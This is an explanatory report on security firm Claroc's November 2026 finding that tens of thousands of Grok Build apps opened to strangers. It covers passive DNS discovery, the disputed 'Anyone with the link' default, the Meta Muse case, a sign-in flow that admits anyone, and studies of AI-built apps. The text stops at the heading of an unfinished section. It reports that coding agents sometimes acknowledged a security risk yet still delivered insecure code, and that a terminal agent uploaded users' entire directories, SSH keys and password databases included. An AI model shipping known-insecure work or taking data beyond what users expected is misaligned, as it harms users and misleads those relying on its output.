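# Sensitive data exposed in apps built with Grok Build: what Claroc found in November 2026

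## Grok Build, its maker and the firm that examined it

On 10 November 2026 the security firm Claroc reported that 35,578 web apps made with Grok Build, a tool inside the Grok chatbot, opened without a sign-in for anyone with the address. Most were games, landing pages and calculators, but Claroc estimated that about one in ten held internal business or personal data. *Over 35,000 Grok-Built Apps Exposed Online, Some Leaking Confidential Data and Passwords* (The Hacker News, 2026) lists some of it: a confidential onboarding plan for a new sales hire, a directory where anyone could look up more than 3,500 staff of a hospital group, a clinical briefing about one intensive-care patient, and a contractor's timesheet whose code contained every employee's password in plain text. The creators had published the apps themselves, so Claroc could see this material without breaking into anything. It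 is unknown whether anyone besides Claroc collected the data (Popular AI, 2026, *Researchers found 35,578 Grok-built apps open to strangers. Some contained confidential data*).

### From a typed request to a grok.me address

A web app is a program that runs in a browser, so a visitor needs only its address and installs nothing. Making one normally takes people who can write the code and put it on a server. Grok Build does both. According to xAI's launch post, *Introducing Build Mode* (2026), the user describes an idea in the chat, Grok writes the code, and a working preview appears in the conversation. The user can then ask for changes in the same way, such as a different layout or an extra feature, and never has to look at the code. One of xAI's demonstrations began with a request for a peaceful 3D driving game in an endless forest, with no missions or timers. Anyone can play the result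 at driver.grok.me.

An app stays private until its creator clicks Publish. It then gets its own address under grok.me or under a domain the creator already owns.

In the example above, "driver.grok.me" is a hostname, the part of a web address that names the site. Anything after the next slash is the path, which points to a page within the site. Before a browser can reach a site, it has to ask the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory, for the hostname's numerical address. This request is called a DNS lookup. According to Popular AI, the lookup contains the hostname but not the path, and it can leave a record behind. Since every published Grok Build app has its own hostname, a record of the lookup identifies the particular app.

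The data people put into these apps depends partly on what xAI suggested they build. In its launch post, xAI suggested games and portfolios, but also planners, trackers and "internal utilities", and its product page offers internal tools that handle real workflows. Both pages mention connectors, which link Grok to outside services so that it can fetch a business's data and turn it into charts and filterable tables. An app can also have a database that keeps whatever visitors type in; Grok set one up for a contact list that Claroc built as a test. Some data is in the app's code, as the timesheet passwords were. An app that somebody made in a chat, without thinking of it as a company system, can therefore easily hold the same records as one.

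### Launch, July and August 2026

The tool launched on 28 July 2026 as Build Mode, an early beta available on the web and in the phone apps only to subscribers to SuperGrok Heavy, the top Grok plan. The launch post said that a finished app could go "to a link anyone can open". It suggested sharing the link with a team but did not mention any way to keep other people out.

Three weeks later, SpaceXAI made the tool generally available on every plan and called it Grok Build (*Grok Build on web and mobile*, 19 August 2026). Many of the new features helped apps reach other people. Each app now had a cover picture that appeared wherever someone pasted its link. Apps shared on X appeared in the feed as banners with their creators' handles. A feature called Remix let others copy a published app and adapt it.

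Other additions were for people building working tools. Creators could send whole projects to GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and let their apps call Grok's own models for text, images and voice. A feature called Secrets keeps API keys (the passwords that one program uses to reach another company's service) outside the app's code. SpaceXAI says Secrets is for keys to third-party services, so it may not help someone whose app has its own users' names and passwords written into the script.

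The same post, from 19 August, told creators that they could make an app available to only themselves, anyone with the link, or the whole internet. Basenor's *Grok Adds App Sharing and Access Controls for Builders* (2026), an article on an online shop's blog, dates the sharing controls to 20 August and describes visibility controls before then as limited. Basenor also lists an option for sharing with a team, which SpaceXAI's post does not, so the 20 August update may have added that option to an existing choice, though a shop blog is thin evidence for this. Either way, creators had some means of restricting their apps for nearly twelve weeks before Claroc published.

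People seem to have taken to the tool quickly. Claroc's report came out just fifteen weeks after the first beta, and for the first three of those weeks only one group of subscribers could use the tool.

### The coding agent with the same name

Grok Build is also the name of a different product, a coding agent that programmers run in the terminal, the text window where they type commands. A coding agent is a program that uses an AI model to write and change code in the files it can access. The terminal tool seems to have had the name first. It was already in the news as Grok Build in mid-July, before the chat tool launched under the name Build Mode.

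The terminal tool was in the news because of a privacy incident of its own. On 15 July, a day after complaints had spread, the developer Simon Willison (2026) wrote in *xai-org/grok-build, now open source* that running the command in a directory could upload the entire directory to the company's Google Cloud storage. One user said they had run it in their home directory, where a person's files are kept, and watched it upload SSH keys (credentials for logging in to other machines), a password manager's database, documents, photos and videos. Willison had seen no official explanation for the uploads. The company disabled the feature, Elon Musk promised that all the user data uploaded up to then would be deleted, and within about a day the company had released the tool's entire code under an open-source licence.

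The July case is separate from the one Claroc reported, though both concern private data and something called Grok Build. In July, files went from users' own computers to the company's storage, and users complained that they had not expected it. In the case Claroc reported, creators had put the data into apps and published them, and strangers on the internet could then read it. The Hacker News also treats the chat builder and the terminal tool as separate products that share a name.

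The chat builder and the terminal tool are connected. A creator can export a chat-built app to GitHub and keep working on it in the terminal tool, and Basenor lists the command line among the places where the August sharing controls took effect.

### xAI, SpaceXAI and SpaceXSI

The company behind Grok has had three names, and all three appear in accounts of Grok Build. Musk founded it as xAI in 2023. It took over X, formerly Twitter, in March 2025, and SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, took over xAI in February 2026. After that, the name SpaceXAI began to appear for the AI business. Musk used it in July in his promise about data uploaded to the company. It also appeared in the announcement of 19 August and, that same month, on the company's GitHub page, which lists the terminal tool among its projects.

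By 22 October the name had changed again, to SpaceXSI. The "SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", as in the title of SpaceXSI's *Introducing the SpaceX Super Intelligence Partner Network* (2026), an announcement for firms that build products and services with Grok. In November The Hacker News described SpaceXSI as the company formerly known as xAI, leaving out the name in between. These documents show that each name was in use by a certain date, but not when the company adopted it. Usage also overlapped, as Willison was still writing "xAI" in the same week that Musk wrote "SpaceXAI". The company's website and GitHub page still have "xai" in their addresses.

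SpaceXSI looks more like a part of SpaceX than an independent firm. Kovar (2026), who wrote *SpaceX Launches Grok AI Partner Program* for the trade magazine CRN, treated the partner network as SpaceX's own programme and sent the request for comment to SpaceX.

Creators show off their apps on X, among other places. X's staff also built some of the apps, and Claroc traced 24 of the open ones to people working at X or SpaceXSI. That count does not include Tesla, the carmaker that Musk also leads.

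### Claroc and its interest in the subject

Claroc sells security services for apps that people build with AI, and its report on Grok Build ends by advertising them. *Grok Build* (2026), an article on KIberblick, a German site for IT professionals, notes this and adds that the report explains its method openly. Claroc has a commercial interest in the subject because firms in this business gain customers when companies start to worry about what their employees have been building in chatbots.

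Claroc's commercial motive casts more doubt on some of its findings than on others. Anybody with a browser can check whether an app opens without a sign-in, so the motive gives little reason to doubt that finding. SpaceXSI also took all 24 staff-built apps offline after Claroc reported them, which is hard to explain if they had not been open. The severity ratings are more open to bias, because Claroc applied its own scale to its own reading of the material when it rated roughly 2% of the open apps as high or critical, and a seller of security services has some reason to lean towards alarm. In the same report, however, Claroc describes most of the open apps as harmless.

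Claroc had published a similar finding about a much larger company three weeks earlier. Its Grok report is titled "GhostShares 2, Grok Build Apps", and the first GhostShares report dealt with Muse, Meta's AI agent. KIberblick's *Meta Muse* (2026) explains how Muse conversations were exposed. When a user shared a conversation, Meta gave it a hostname made up of the conversation's title and a random identifier. Nobody could have guessed the identifier, but opening the link triggered a DNS lookup. Commercial archives collect such lookups and make them searchable, a practice known as passive DNS, and security analysts use them to trace attacks and phishing. Claroc searched one of these archives for Muse's domain and found more than 6,800 shared conversations, including their titles. Among them were a loan application, an internal revenue analysis written for a managing director, and a staff holiday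 schedule with names.

*One DNS Query Revealed 6,800 Meta Muse Chat Links* (Ofonagoro, 2026) and IBTimes UK's *Meta's Muse AI Under Fire After Researchers Uncover 6,800 Share Links* (2026) both report that Meta suspended sharing. On 22 October David Singleton acknowledged in an update about Muse on X that a design flaw had made some shared addresses discoverable through passive DNS. This is probably the best evidence that Claroc's search method finds real exposures, because Meta had the most reason to play the matter down. The Muse case also makes the choice of the next subject easy to understand, because Grok Build was another popular AI tool that gave everything its users shared a separate hostname under a single domain.

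### Authentication and authorization

Claroc's headline figure covers apps that opened without a sign-in. An app that requires one can still show data to the wrong people, because it may identify a user correctly but fail to limit what that user can see.

Authentication is checking who a visitor is. An app can do this with a password or with a "Continue with Google" button, which has Google confirm that the visitor controls a particular account. Authorization is checking what that visitor may see or change. For a sales team's customer list, this means checking whether the account's owner belongs to the team, and perhaps which customers that person may edit. An app that uses Google sign-in without authorization identifies its visitors but lets in anyone with a Google account.

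Popular AI adds that authorization has to cover the underlying data as well as the screen visitors see. An app may hide the customer table from outsiders, but if its database returns data to anyone who requests it directly, an outsider with a little technical knowledge can still fetch the table.

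## How a published app became open and findable

An app's access setting is the creator's choice of who may open the app, and it applies before any sign-in the app itself has. Even if the setting lets everybody in, strangers can't open the app until they have its address. The apps in Claroc's report had an open setting and an address that had leaked. An invented example is probably the easiest way to show how this happens to a creator who has done nothing unusual.

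### An invented app, from the chat to a stranger's browser

Suppose the manager of a garden centre wants to stop planning staff holidays on paper. She describes a planner to Grok and pastes in the names and phone numbers of her fourteen staff, along with the reasons for two long absences. She gets a working calendar in the chat, and nobody else can open it yet.

The manager's staff need to see the planner too, so she clicks Publish. The next screen asks who may open the app. In the paid account Claroc used, The Hacker News reports, a creator could pick "Only you" or "Invited users", but the screen started on "Anyone with the link". She takes this to mean the people she sends the link to, which is what she wants, so she leaves it selected. "Only you" would keep her staff out, and "Invited users" looks like extra work for fourteen people who may never have used Grok.

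Grok suggests four random words as the app's name, such as copper, lantern, quiet and otter, and she accepts them. Together with grok.me, they form a hostname that doesn't suggest a garden centre and that nobody would type by accident. She posts the link in the staff group chat.

One of the staff taps the link. The phone sends the DNS lookup to a resolver, a server that handles lookups for many users and usually belongs to their internet provider. The planner loads a fraction of a second later. The first lookup may have happened before anybody tapped the link, because software that shows an app's cover picture next to a pasted link generally has to contact the app's address to get the picture.

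The lookup may pass a sensor on its way between servers. Passive DNS services collect the hostnames that such sensors record, along with the numerical address each one led to and usually the dates on which the sensors first and last saw the pair. DomainTools, a security company with its own sensor network, says the network has been recording for more than a decade. Analysts use these records to find, for example, which other names lead to the same server as a phishing site, so they have little interest in who made the lookup. The garden centre's four words are now in a database that the manager has never heard of. One recorded lookup is enough to put them there, but not every lookup passes a sensor, so some published apps are presumably missing from the archives.

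A stranger can then find the holiday planner without knowing that the garden centre exists. Anyone with an account at one of these services can search its records by pattern, and the addresses of apps published under grok.me all have the same ending, so a single search can return a long list of them. The stranger opens one after another and finds mostly games, but eventually the planner loads with the names, the phone numbers and the two absences. The access setting lets him in because, like the staff, he has the link.

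If the manager had chosen "Invited users", the stranger would still have found the hostname through the search, but would then have been asked to sign in. The manager can still switch to that setting later. It will keep out anyone she has not invited, but it will not remove the hostname from the archive or undo any earlier visit.

### Why four random words did not help

About half of the names that Claroc found followed the four-word pattern. Assume, for the sake of the arithmetic, that Grok draws each word at random from a list of 2,000. The number of possible names is then

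2,000 × 2,000 × 2,000 × 2,000 = 2,000⁴ = 1.6 × 10¹³,

or 16 trillion. Someone who wanted the garden centre's planner in particular, and tried 1,000 names a second, would need about 500 years to get through them all and would find it after 250 on average.

A stranger looking for any app, rather than a particular one, has better odds. Claroc identified 43,601 hostnames under grok.me, according to Popular AI, and half of that is roughly 21,800 four-word names. With 16 trillion possible names, about one guess in 730 million would find an app. At 1,000 guesses a second, that is one app every eight and a half days, and most of those apps would be games. SpaceXSI would also have plenty of time to notice and block a visitor making so many failed requests.

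The 2,000-word list is only an assumption, and guessing could be much easier or harder if the real list is a different length. With 500 words, there would be 62.5 billion possible names, and the same guesser would find an app about every 48 minutes.

Someone searching a passive DNS archive doesn't have to guess among the 16 trillion possible names, because the archive lists names that somebody has already looked up. A name of forty random characters would be as easy to read there as one made from the words copper, lantern, quiet and otter. Making a name hard to guess only helps while it is also hard to obtain in other ways. Claroc had made this point in its October report on Meta's Muse, from which KIberblick quotes the remark that "a hostname is not a secret".

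Apps whose names don't follow the pattern may be more exposed. Grok suggests the random words, but creators can evidently choose something else, since xAI's own driving game is called "driver". Anyone can guess short, descriptive names by trying ordinary words, without using an archive. Someone scanning a long list for company data would also open an app with "payroll" in its name well before one named with random words.

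### Why the path stays out of DNS

A browser needs only the hostname to find the right server, so it splits a web address at the slash after the hostname. It looks up the hostname, connects to the server, and then sends the path, normally over an encrypted connection. The DNS resolver never receives the path, so a sensor that monitors DNS traffic cannot record it.

All shared Google Docs documents have the same hostname, and each document's long random identifier comes after the slash. DNS records therefore show only that someone went to Google Docs, so "anyone with the link" means roughly what most people think it means. Grok Build uses the same phrase for links that identify the app by its hostname, and a creator who knows the phrase from shared documents has no obvious reason to suspect a difference.

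There is still a decent reason to give each app its own hostname. Code from one hostname normally cannot read what the browser has stored for another. Grok Build publishes code that Grok wrote for thousands of people who may never have looked at it. If all those apps shared one hostname, a malicious app could try to read data that a visitor's browser had saved for another app. KIberblick advises developers of sharing features to put identifiers in the path and leave titles out of the address. That is sound advice for a document or a chat transcript, but for an app that runs its own code, it would replace one risk with another.

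Hostnames would be hard to keep secret even without passive DNS services, because they also turn up in other places that KIberblick lists. Company networks and monitoring tools often log the sites that employees visit. If a site has its own certificate (the file that proves its identity to browsers), its hostname also appears in public certificate logs.

A path can also leak, but in other ways. Popular AI points out that people can forward a full link and that search engines can index it. In August 2025, Forbes reported that Google and other search engines had indexed more than 370,000 Grok conversations. Users had pressed a share button, usually to show a conversation to someone they knew, and Grok had created a web page for it that search engines could list. The identifier in those links was in the path, so they did not leak through DNS. Something similar happened at the end of July 2026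 to shared conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. KIberblick attributes that case to links that were already public somewhere on the web.

A search engine could find a Grok Build app once the intended recipient opened it, whereas in the Claude case somebody had to post a link where one would come across it.

### Muse, where the hostname held the title

Muse had the same weakness in October 2026, and two differences made it worse. TechSpot's *Meta suspends Muse sharing after sensitive documents turn up in shared chats* (2026) notes that the titles in the hostnames could appear in searchable DNS records, so anyone searching those records could learn the subject of a conversation without opening it. Muse also had no equivalent of "Invited users". According to Claroc, Muse shared conversations only by link, so users could not let one person read a conversation without opening the page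 to everyone.

Muse's robots.txt file contained instructions for search engines not to crawl the shared conversations. Crawlers follow such instructions voluntarily, and the file has no effect on people using browsers or on DNS archives. Claroc also found more than 75 saved Muse pages on urlscan.io, a public service that checks suspicious links and keeps copies of what it loads.

According to KIberblick, the researchers found roughly 6,800 conversations and opened only a few hundred, although Washenko (2026), in *Meta suspends Muse chats sharing feature after it left private details exposed*, writes that they accessed 6,800. Most of the conversations they opened were harmless, such as small firms' quotes and calendars of events. Others were notes for a confidential talk with a recruiter, including the time and the name of an internal contact, and a to-do list with a bank's fraud warning and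 part of an account number. The larger figure is therefore the number of conversations a stranger could have found, and it is unknown how many of the unopened ones held something private. Claroc reported no sign that anyone had misused the conversations.

Claroc reported the problem to Meta on 8 October, through Meta's programme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws, and published its findings on 18 October. Ars Technica covered the story two days later, and in reply to its questions Meta announced that it would suspend sharing and review how easily people could find the links. Slashdot's *Meta Muse Exposes Users' Personal, Business Secrets When They Share Conversations* (2026) describes the suspension as lasting while Meta considers changes. David Singleton wrote in a post on 22 October, "We disabled sharing immediately". That is fair if counted from publication, but less so if counted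 from Claroc's report to Meta, twelve days before the suspension was announced.

The suspension worked. On 20 October Claroc revisited 40 shared conversations that had previously been open, and none of them loaded. However, the archives still hold the hostnames and titles. Some titles alone may reveal more than the user would like, and Meta can do nothing about copies held by others.

Grok Build's position was better in two ways, since a four-word name reveals nothing about the app and a creator could choose a setting that kept strangers out. But Meta could end its exposure by switching off one feature. If SpaceXSI did the same, it would take down thousands of games and landing pages that their creators want everyone to see.

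By 20 October at the latest, well before Claroc's report on Grok Build, the press had explained how outsiders find users' shared pages that have separate hostnames. Any company that hosted pages this way could have known about the method.

### The dispute over the default

SpaceXSI disputes that the tool makes apps public by default. *马斯克自家AI暴露自家机密？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports the company's reply that Grok apps stay private until their creators choose to share them, that publishing takes several steps, and that staff accounts start at "Only you". Claroc does not dispute that creators have to publish on purpose. According to KIberblick, it argues that extra clicks don't protect anything if the final setting already gives everyone access.

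Both accounts can be true because they concern different moments and different people. "Private until shared" describes an app before its creator clicks Publish, while Claroc describes the screen that appears afterwards. The "Only you" default applies to staff, and Claroc was a paying customer. The garden centre's manager could follow every step SpaceXSI has in mind and still end up with an open planner, without ever deciding who could access it.

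Perhaps more telling, SpaceXSI's reported statement does not say that customers' accounts also start at "Only you", which would have been the natural answer to Claroc. By mentioning staff accounts separately, the company also confirmed that the default can differ between accounts, and that somebody at SpaceXSI thought the closed setting was better for its own people.

Claroc's evidence on the default comes from a single paid account, which is thin for a tool available on every plan. Free accounts may have a different default, and SpaceXAI could have changed it between August and November. SpaceXAI's August announcement provides some support for Claroc's finding. It includes an illustration of the publish screen for an app still marked "Not published", with the access field set to "Anyone with the link". This matches what Claroc saw, although an illustration does not prove what customers got.

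The argument about the number of steps is weaker. xAI's product page, written for the early beta, advertised that "One click publishes it to a live link". Publishing may well have gained steps since then, and the conversation with Grok could count as one of them. But a company that advertises how easy its product makes publishing is not in a good position to call the procedure a safeguard. Januschewsky (2026), a consultant who advises small firms on AI, also rejects the company's answer in *Grok-Apps offen*, and blames the preselected setting combined with hostnames that outsiders can find.

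The default setting may not explain the 24 open apps from staff at SpaceXSI and X. If staff accounts already defaulted to "Only you" when the apps were published, someone changed the setting for each one, probably because employees wanted colleagues to see their work and thought "Anyone with the link" was private enough. But the reported statement gives no date for the staff default, which may be newer than the apps, and some employees may have published from personal accounts. In either case, the preselected setting could have exposed the apps.

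It is also unclear how well the staff default works, because nobody outside the company knows how many apps its employees have published. If they have published several thousand, the 24 open ones would suggest that "Only you" kept nearly everything closed, but 24 out of 30 would be a failure.

If employees did open their apps by hand, a safer default would solve only part of the problem, by helping people who click through the publish screen without reading it. The garden centre's manager might have opened her app anyway. She wants fourteen people to see the planner, which "Only you" does not allow, and sharing the link is the quickest way. She doesn't know that strangers can find a link she never sent them.

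xAI's July post said plainly that anyone could open the link, but its advice to share the link with "your team or anyone else who needs it" made it sound as though the creator controlled who would have it. The August post listed "anyone with the link" and "the whole internet" as separate choices, so a reader would naturally conclude that the first group was smaller. Neither post mentions that there is hardly any difference between the two when an app's hostname is in a searchable archive, because anyone on the internet can find the link by searching.

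The choices in the August post also differ from those on the screen Claroc saw, which included "Invited users" but no option called the whole internet. The company may have changed the settings in between, or the announcement may have described them loosely. Basenor used the word "discoverable" for fully public apps. Someone who read about the tool in August could reasonably have believed that an app becomes discoverable only if its creator picks the most public option.

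Of the apps still online, 94.7% were open, but that share doesn't measure how much harm the default did. Most of the apps were harmless, and their creators would probably have chosen an open setting whatever the screen had suggested. The default matters for the roughly one in ten that held internal or personal data, and it is impossible to tell how many of their creators left the setting unchanged and how many chose to make the app open.

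### The same kind of address with a different default

ChatGPT's app builder also gives every app its own hostname. The Hacker News reports that when Claroc's researchers shared an app there, access was set to "Only me" until they changed it. A stranger could find such an app in a passive DNS archive, as described above, but could not open it.

OpenAI had the same technical reasons as SpaceXSI to give each app a separate hostname, but it chose a default under which a leaked hostname does no damage. This is good evidence that separate hostnames do not have to expose anybody's data. SpaceXSI could have chosen such a default too, and says it does so for its staff.

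The comparison is weaker evidence about how people behave, because it concerns the setting an app starts with. The Hacker News doesn't report how many ChatGPT apps their owners have since opened up. Anyone who builds a tool for a team eventually has to change the setting from "Only me", and a person who then picks the widest setting is exposed just as the garden centre was, though ChatGPT's default at least makes them choose. Counting open ChatGPT apps using the same archives would show how much difference having to choose makes.

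## Why a sign-in screen did not always protect the data

If an app's access setting lets in anyone with the link, only the app's own code, which Grok writes, can protect the data. To see what access controls Grok would produce, Claroc's researchers had it build two apps and filled them with invented data. One was a contact list, and the other was a customer list for a sales team of four.

Popular AI reports that visitors could add records to the contact list without signing in. This is the less worrying result, because many apps, such as guest books and newsletter forms, are meant to take entries from strangers, and it is unclear how precisely Claroc told Grok who should be able to add records to this one. Still, few people would want strangers to be able to enter a false phone number for a real supplier in their contact list.

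The customer list is more worrying because it looked protected. The fullest account is henry (2026), *马斯克Grok泄露自家机密！SpaceX特斯拉工资绩效全曝光，患者隐私也没逃过*, an article for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. The app showed visitors sign-in buttons for Google and X, and its code checked whether the person signing in was on the team. Grok had therefore included a check meant to limit who could see the list, but it had put two steps in the wrong order.

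### Joining the team before the check

The app handled a new visitor like this:

1. The visitor signs in with Google.
2. The app adds the account to the team.
3. The app checks whether the account is on the team.
4. The app opens the customer records.

Everyone passes step 3 because step 2 has just made them a member. henry compares this to adding someone to a group chat and then checking whether they are in the group. Claroc's researchers signed in with a Google account that nobody had invited. They could see every customer record, and they edited one and deleted another.

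An error like this is easy to miss because the app fails only when an outsider signs in. The four salespeople can all get in, as they should, and anyone who opens the app in a private window sees only the sign-in screen. Even the code contains a membership check. Claroc's advice to organisations, as KIberblick relays it, therefore includes testing every sign-in with an outside account.

The mistake may come from code that works well elsewhere. A shop or forum normally creates an account for anyone who signs in for the first time, which is harmless because the account gives access only to that person's own orders or posts. In the customer list, the same step gave new users access to the whole team's records.

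Swapping steps 2 and 3 would not be enough. The team list would start out empty, so the app would turn away the four salespeople along with everyone else. The app needs a list that people cannot join just by signing in:

```
when someone asks to read, add, edit or delete a record:
    account = the account that Google or X has confirmed
    if there is no confirmed account: refuse
    if account is not on the team list: refuse
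    carry out the request

when someone asks to put a new account on the team list:
    if the person asking is not the team's owner: refuse
    add the new account
```

A real sales tool might need finer rules, such as letting all four people read the list but only one delete from it. Those rules would go just before the line that carries out the request.

### Guarding the data as well as the page

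The pseudocode checks membership whenever someone requests data, not only when someone opens the page. The browser usually loads the page first. The page is a program, which then requests the records from a data interface, an address on the server that returns data instead of a page. Any visitor can see these requests in the browser's built-in developer tools, copy one and send it again without using the page. If only the page checks membership, the data interface will return the records to an outsider who sends the copied request. Hiding the delete button from outsiders has the same weakness, because a visitor can still send the request that the button would have sent.

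This happened in 2025 to apps made with Lovable, another tool that builds web apps from written requests. In *Statement on CVE-2025-48757*, Palmer (2025) reports finding in March of that year that Lovable apps often lacked secure row-level security, the database rules that determine which rows each user may read or change. Lovable apps ran mostly in the browser and sent their requests straight to the database, so they relied mainly on these rules to protect data. Palmer's technical note, *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), explains that an attacker needed only the app's public key, which every visitor's browser receives. A direct request with that key bypassed any controls on the page and could return personal data and credentials, and in some projects it could also write to the database.

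Grok's own access setting does cover both the page and the data interface. According to henry, Claroc found that a stranger could reach neither under "Only you", and that unpublishing an app took it offline within seconds. If "Invited users" works the same way, it would have kept outsiders away from the customer list's faulty sign-in. But a creator who sees that the app already has a Google sign-in button could reasonably conclude that "Anyone with the link" is safe.

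### Eighteen passwords in the timesheet app

The contractor's timesheet had 18 accounts, and the server sent the script with their passwords to the browser of everyone who opened the page.

The simplest way to build a password screen is to put the names and passwords in a script that compares them with what the visitor types. The timesheet app probably did something like this. Such a screen looks like any other sign-in and turns away people who type the wrong password. But a browser has to receive code before it can run it, so the passwords reach the visitor's computer before the visitor types anything, and the visitor can read them with a few clicks in the developer tools.

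Scrambling the passwords would not have helped much, because a script that has to unscramble them must also contain the method. Deng, Fan and Meng (2026), in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, found examples of such scrambling in apps that AI agents had written almost entirely from their users' descriptions. One app kept its users' access tokens in the browser in Base64, a standard way of writing data as text that anyone can reverse, and the code included a comment that this was for a demo. In another project, the agent followed instructions to hide an OpenAI key with a Caesar cipher, which replaces each character with one a fixed distance along, in this case one or two places.

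The comparison also has to happen on the server, because a visitor can change the copy of the script in their own browser so that it accepts every password. The server should store only a salted hash of each password. A hash is the result of a calculation that is easy to do but very hard to reverse, and the salt is random characters mixed in so that two people with the same password get different hashes. When someone signs in, the server repeats the calculation on what they typed and compares the result with the stored hash. A thief who copies the stored hashes still has to guess the passwords.

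Many people reuse passwords, so the 18 passwords might also have opened email or bank accounts. Claroc did not try any of them, so it does not know whether they still worked, even on the timesheet. Closing the app would stop new visitors from getting the list, but anyone who already had a copy would keep it, so the 18 people would need new passwords wherever they had used the old ones.

### Why two test apps cannot give a failure rate

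Strangers could write to both of Claroc's test apps, but a sample of two fits a wide range of failure rates. Suppose that one in four Grok apps with a database had a flaw of this kind. Two apps picked at random would then both have one

1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16

of the time, or about 6%. If nine in ten had a flaw, it would happen 81% of the time. The result makes a high rate more likely than a very low one, but that is about all, and even this assumes that the apps were typical. Claroc chose what to ask for, and one of its two requests was for a team tool, which needs more careful access rules than most of what people make with Grok.

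Another user who typed the same request might have received a secure app. Deng and colleagues had AI agents repeat 70 programming tasks that had originally produced a security flaw, running each task three times under each of eight set-ups. In 123 of the 560 combinations of task and set-up, or 22%, the flaw reappeared in some runs but not in others, even though the task, model and prompt were the same.

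Claroc also could not determine what share of the thousands of open apps let strangers delete records. Testing this requires trying to delete something, and Claroc changed data only in the two apps it had built. It did not sign in to other people's apps, so it does not know how many of them let people join before checking.

### Measured rates in other AI-built apps

Researchers have measured access-control failures in apps from other tools, and their results appear to differ widely. A 2025 scan of 1,645 apps from Lovable's showcase reportedly found 170, or about 10%, in which anyone could read or write to parts of the database without signing in. That figure comes from social media posts about the flaw, gathered on Intruder's page *CVE-2025-48757*, so it is best treated as rough.

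Deng and colleagues found a much higher rate. Of the 200 apps they tested, 128 (64%) had broken access control, which means an app fails to limit what somebody may see or do. They had collected 9,041 open-source apps made with Lovable or with Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, and picked the 200 at random from the web apps that were online. AI agents audited each app's code four times. Another agent then tried to confirm the suspected flaws with harmless probes, and two of the researchers examined what was left, counting a flaw only if both judged that an attacker could exploit it. Of the 1,186 flaws counted, 339 were cases of broken access control. The researchers rated 268 of the 339 as high or critical. Most of them, 261, were in the code on the server, where an app has to enforce its limits on access.

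Much of the gap between 10% and 64% probably comes from what the researchers looked for. The Lovable scan checked only for databases that returned data to people who had not signed in. It would not have flagged Claroc's customer list, which required a Google or X account. Deng and colleagues had the source code and counted every kind of access-control flaw they could confirm, including ones that only a signed-in user could exploit.

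Neither rate can be applied to Grok Build apps as a whole. Only about 1% of the 9,041 apps in the study were games, whereas most of the open Grok apps were harmless things like games, many of which have no records to protect. Multiplying 35,578 by 64% would therefore be meaningless. The study is a better guide to the minority of Grok apps that hold staff or customer records, and it gives good reason to expect that the customer list was not an isolated case. That evidence is still indirect, because the sample included no Grok apps.

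Deng and colleagues identified similar causes. More than half of the flaws (658 of 1,186) broke a rule that the user had never mentioned and that the app could appear to work without. In other cases the agent had started adding protection but didn't finish. One app's sign-in looked up the visitor's email address and let them in without checking a password, with a note in the code to add the check later. Another agent wrote a key check for a new part of an app but left 11 older routes to the server unprotected.

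The public record of the flaw, reproduced in *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), a page from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, rates its severity at 9.3 out of 10. It also includes Lovable's objection to the record, which is that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their own app's data. That is fair to ask of a professional developer, but it is a lot to ask of someone who chose the tool because they cannot write code. Deng and colleagues make much the same objection, describing a mismatch between responsibility and ability.

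Customers can reduce the risk by changing what they ask for. In the repeated tasks, which used OpenAI's models, the original flaw came back in 25.7% of runs with a short, non-expert prompt. Adding that the code should be ready for production cut this to 11.0%. Asking the agent to review its own changes hardly helped (23.8%), and neither did using a stronger model (26.2%). A detailed prompt with technical instructions raised the rate to 45.7%, apparently because the agent followed the instructions more literally and used less judgement. Across all the set-ups, in about a fifth of the runs that brought a flaw back, the agent acknowledged the risk but still delivered the insecure code.

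*The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (Andročec, 2026) tested a more explicit request. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex each built 100 apps twice, once from a plain description and once with an added paragraph of security requirements, including one that users should be able to act only on their own data. With the added paragraph, automated scanners reported about a third fewer problems. Nobody confirmed that an attacker could exploit the reported problems, so this figure doesn't measure the rate of access-control failures. The scanners would probably also have missed the error in Claroc's customer list, because they mainly detect known patterns of bad code, and finding that error requires knowing who is supposed to be on a sales team.

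## How Claroc counted the open apps

Claroc's researchers collected hostnames under grok.me with common subdomain discovery methods. The Hacker News reports that they then loaded each app's first page once without signing in. Their count of open apps relied only on what the server sent back, not on whether an app's own sign-in worked.

A web server begins every reply with a three-digit status code. The code 200 normally means that the page follows, and 401 means that the visitor has to sign in first. A program can therefore sort tens of thousands of addresses without anybody looking at the pages. Popular AI gives the number at each stage:

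| Stage | Number | Share of the stage before |
|---|---|---|
| Hostnames found under grok.me | 43,601 | |
| Addresses tried | 43,551 | 99.9% |
| Live apps | 37,571 | 86.3% |
| Open apps | 35,578 | 94.7% |

The remaining 1,993 live apps returned 401. Since 35,578 and 1,993 add up to 37,571, the total number of live apps, Claroc must have put every live app into one of the two groups. An app that was online but returned some other error presumably counted as offline.

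Popular AI does not explain why Claroc left out 50 of the hostnames, but including them could have changed the result only slightly. Even if all 50 had led to live apps that required a sign-in, the open share would have been 94.6%.

Many of the 5,980 addresses without a live app probably had one once, because a hostname stays in the archives after the creator takes the app down. Others may never have had an app, because an archive can also pick up a lookup for a mistyped address. Some of the apps that were taken down were presumably open while they were online, so strangers could have opened more than 35,578 apps at some point since the July launch.

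### What the 94.7% applies to

The percentage is the number of open apps divided by the number of live ones:

35,578 / 37,571 = 0.947, or 94.7%.

Some coverage applies the 94.7% figure to a different total. The summary of the article on 凤凰网 gives 94.7% as the share of the 43,551 addresses tried that were open, but 35,578 open addresses out of 43,551 is 81.7%. A careful reader of the full article can spot the slip because it also mentions the 37,571 live apps, but someone who sees only the summary in search results cannot. The 81.7% is not much use either, because it counts thousands of addresses with no app behind them as closed apps.

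KIberblick gives the right total in its text, but its summary says that 95% of the web apps built and published with Grok were open. This overstates Claroc's evidence, which covers only the published apps that Claroc found.

The 35,578 apps counted as open probably include some that keep their records safe. Claroc's test app for a sales team asked visitors to sign in, but the server would have sent the page with the sign-in buttons to anybody, so Claroc's test most likely counts such an app as open. That was fair in this case, since any Google account could get in. But another app with the same buttons might check its members properly, and a status code can't distinguish it from one that lets anyone in.

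### Grading what the apps held

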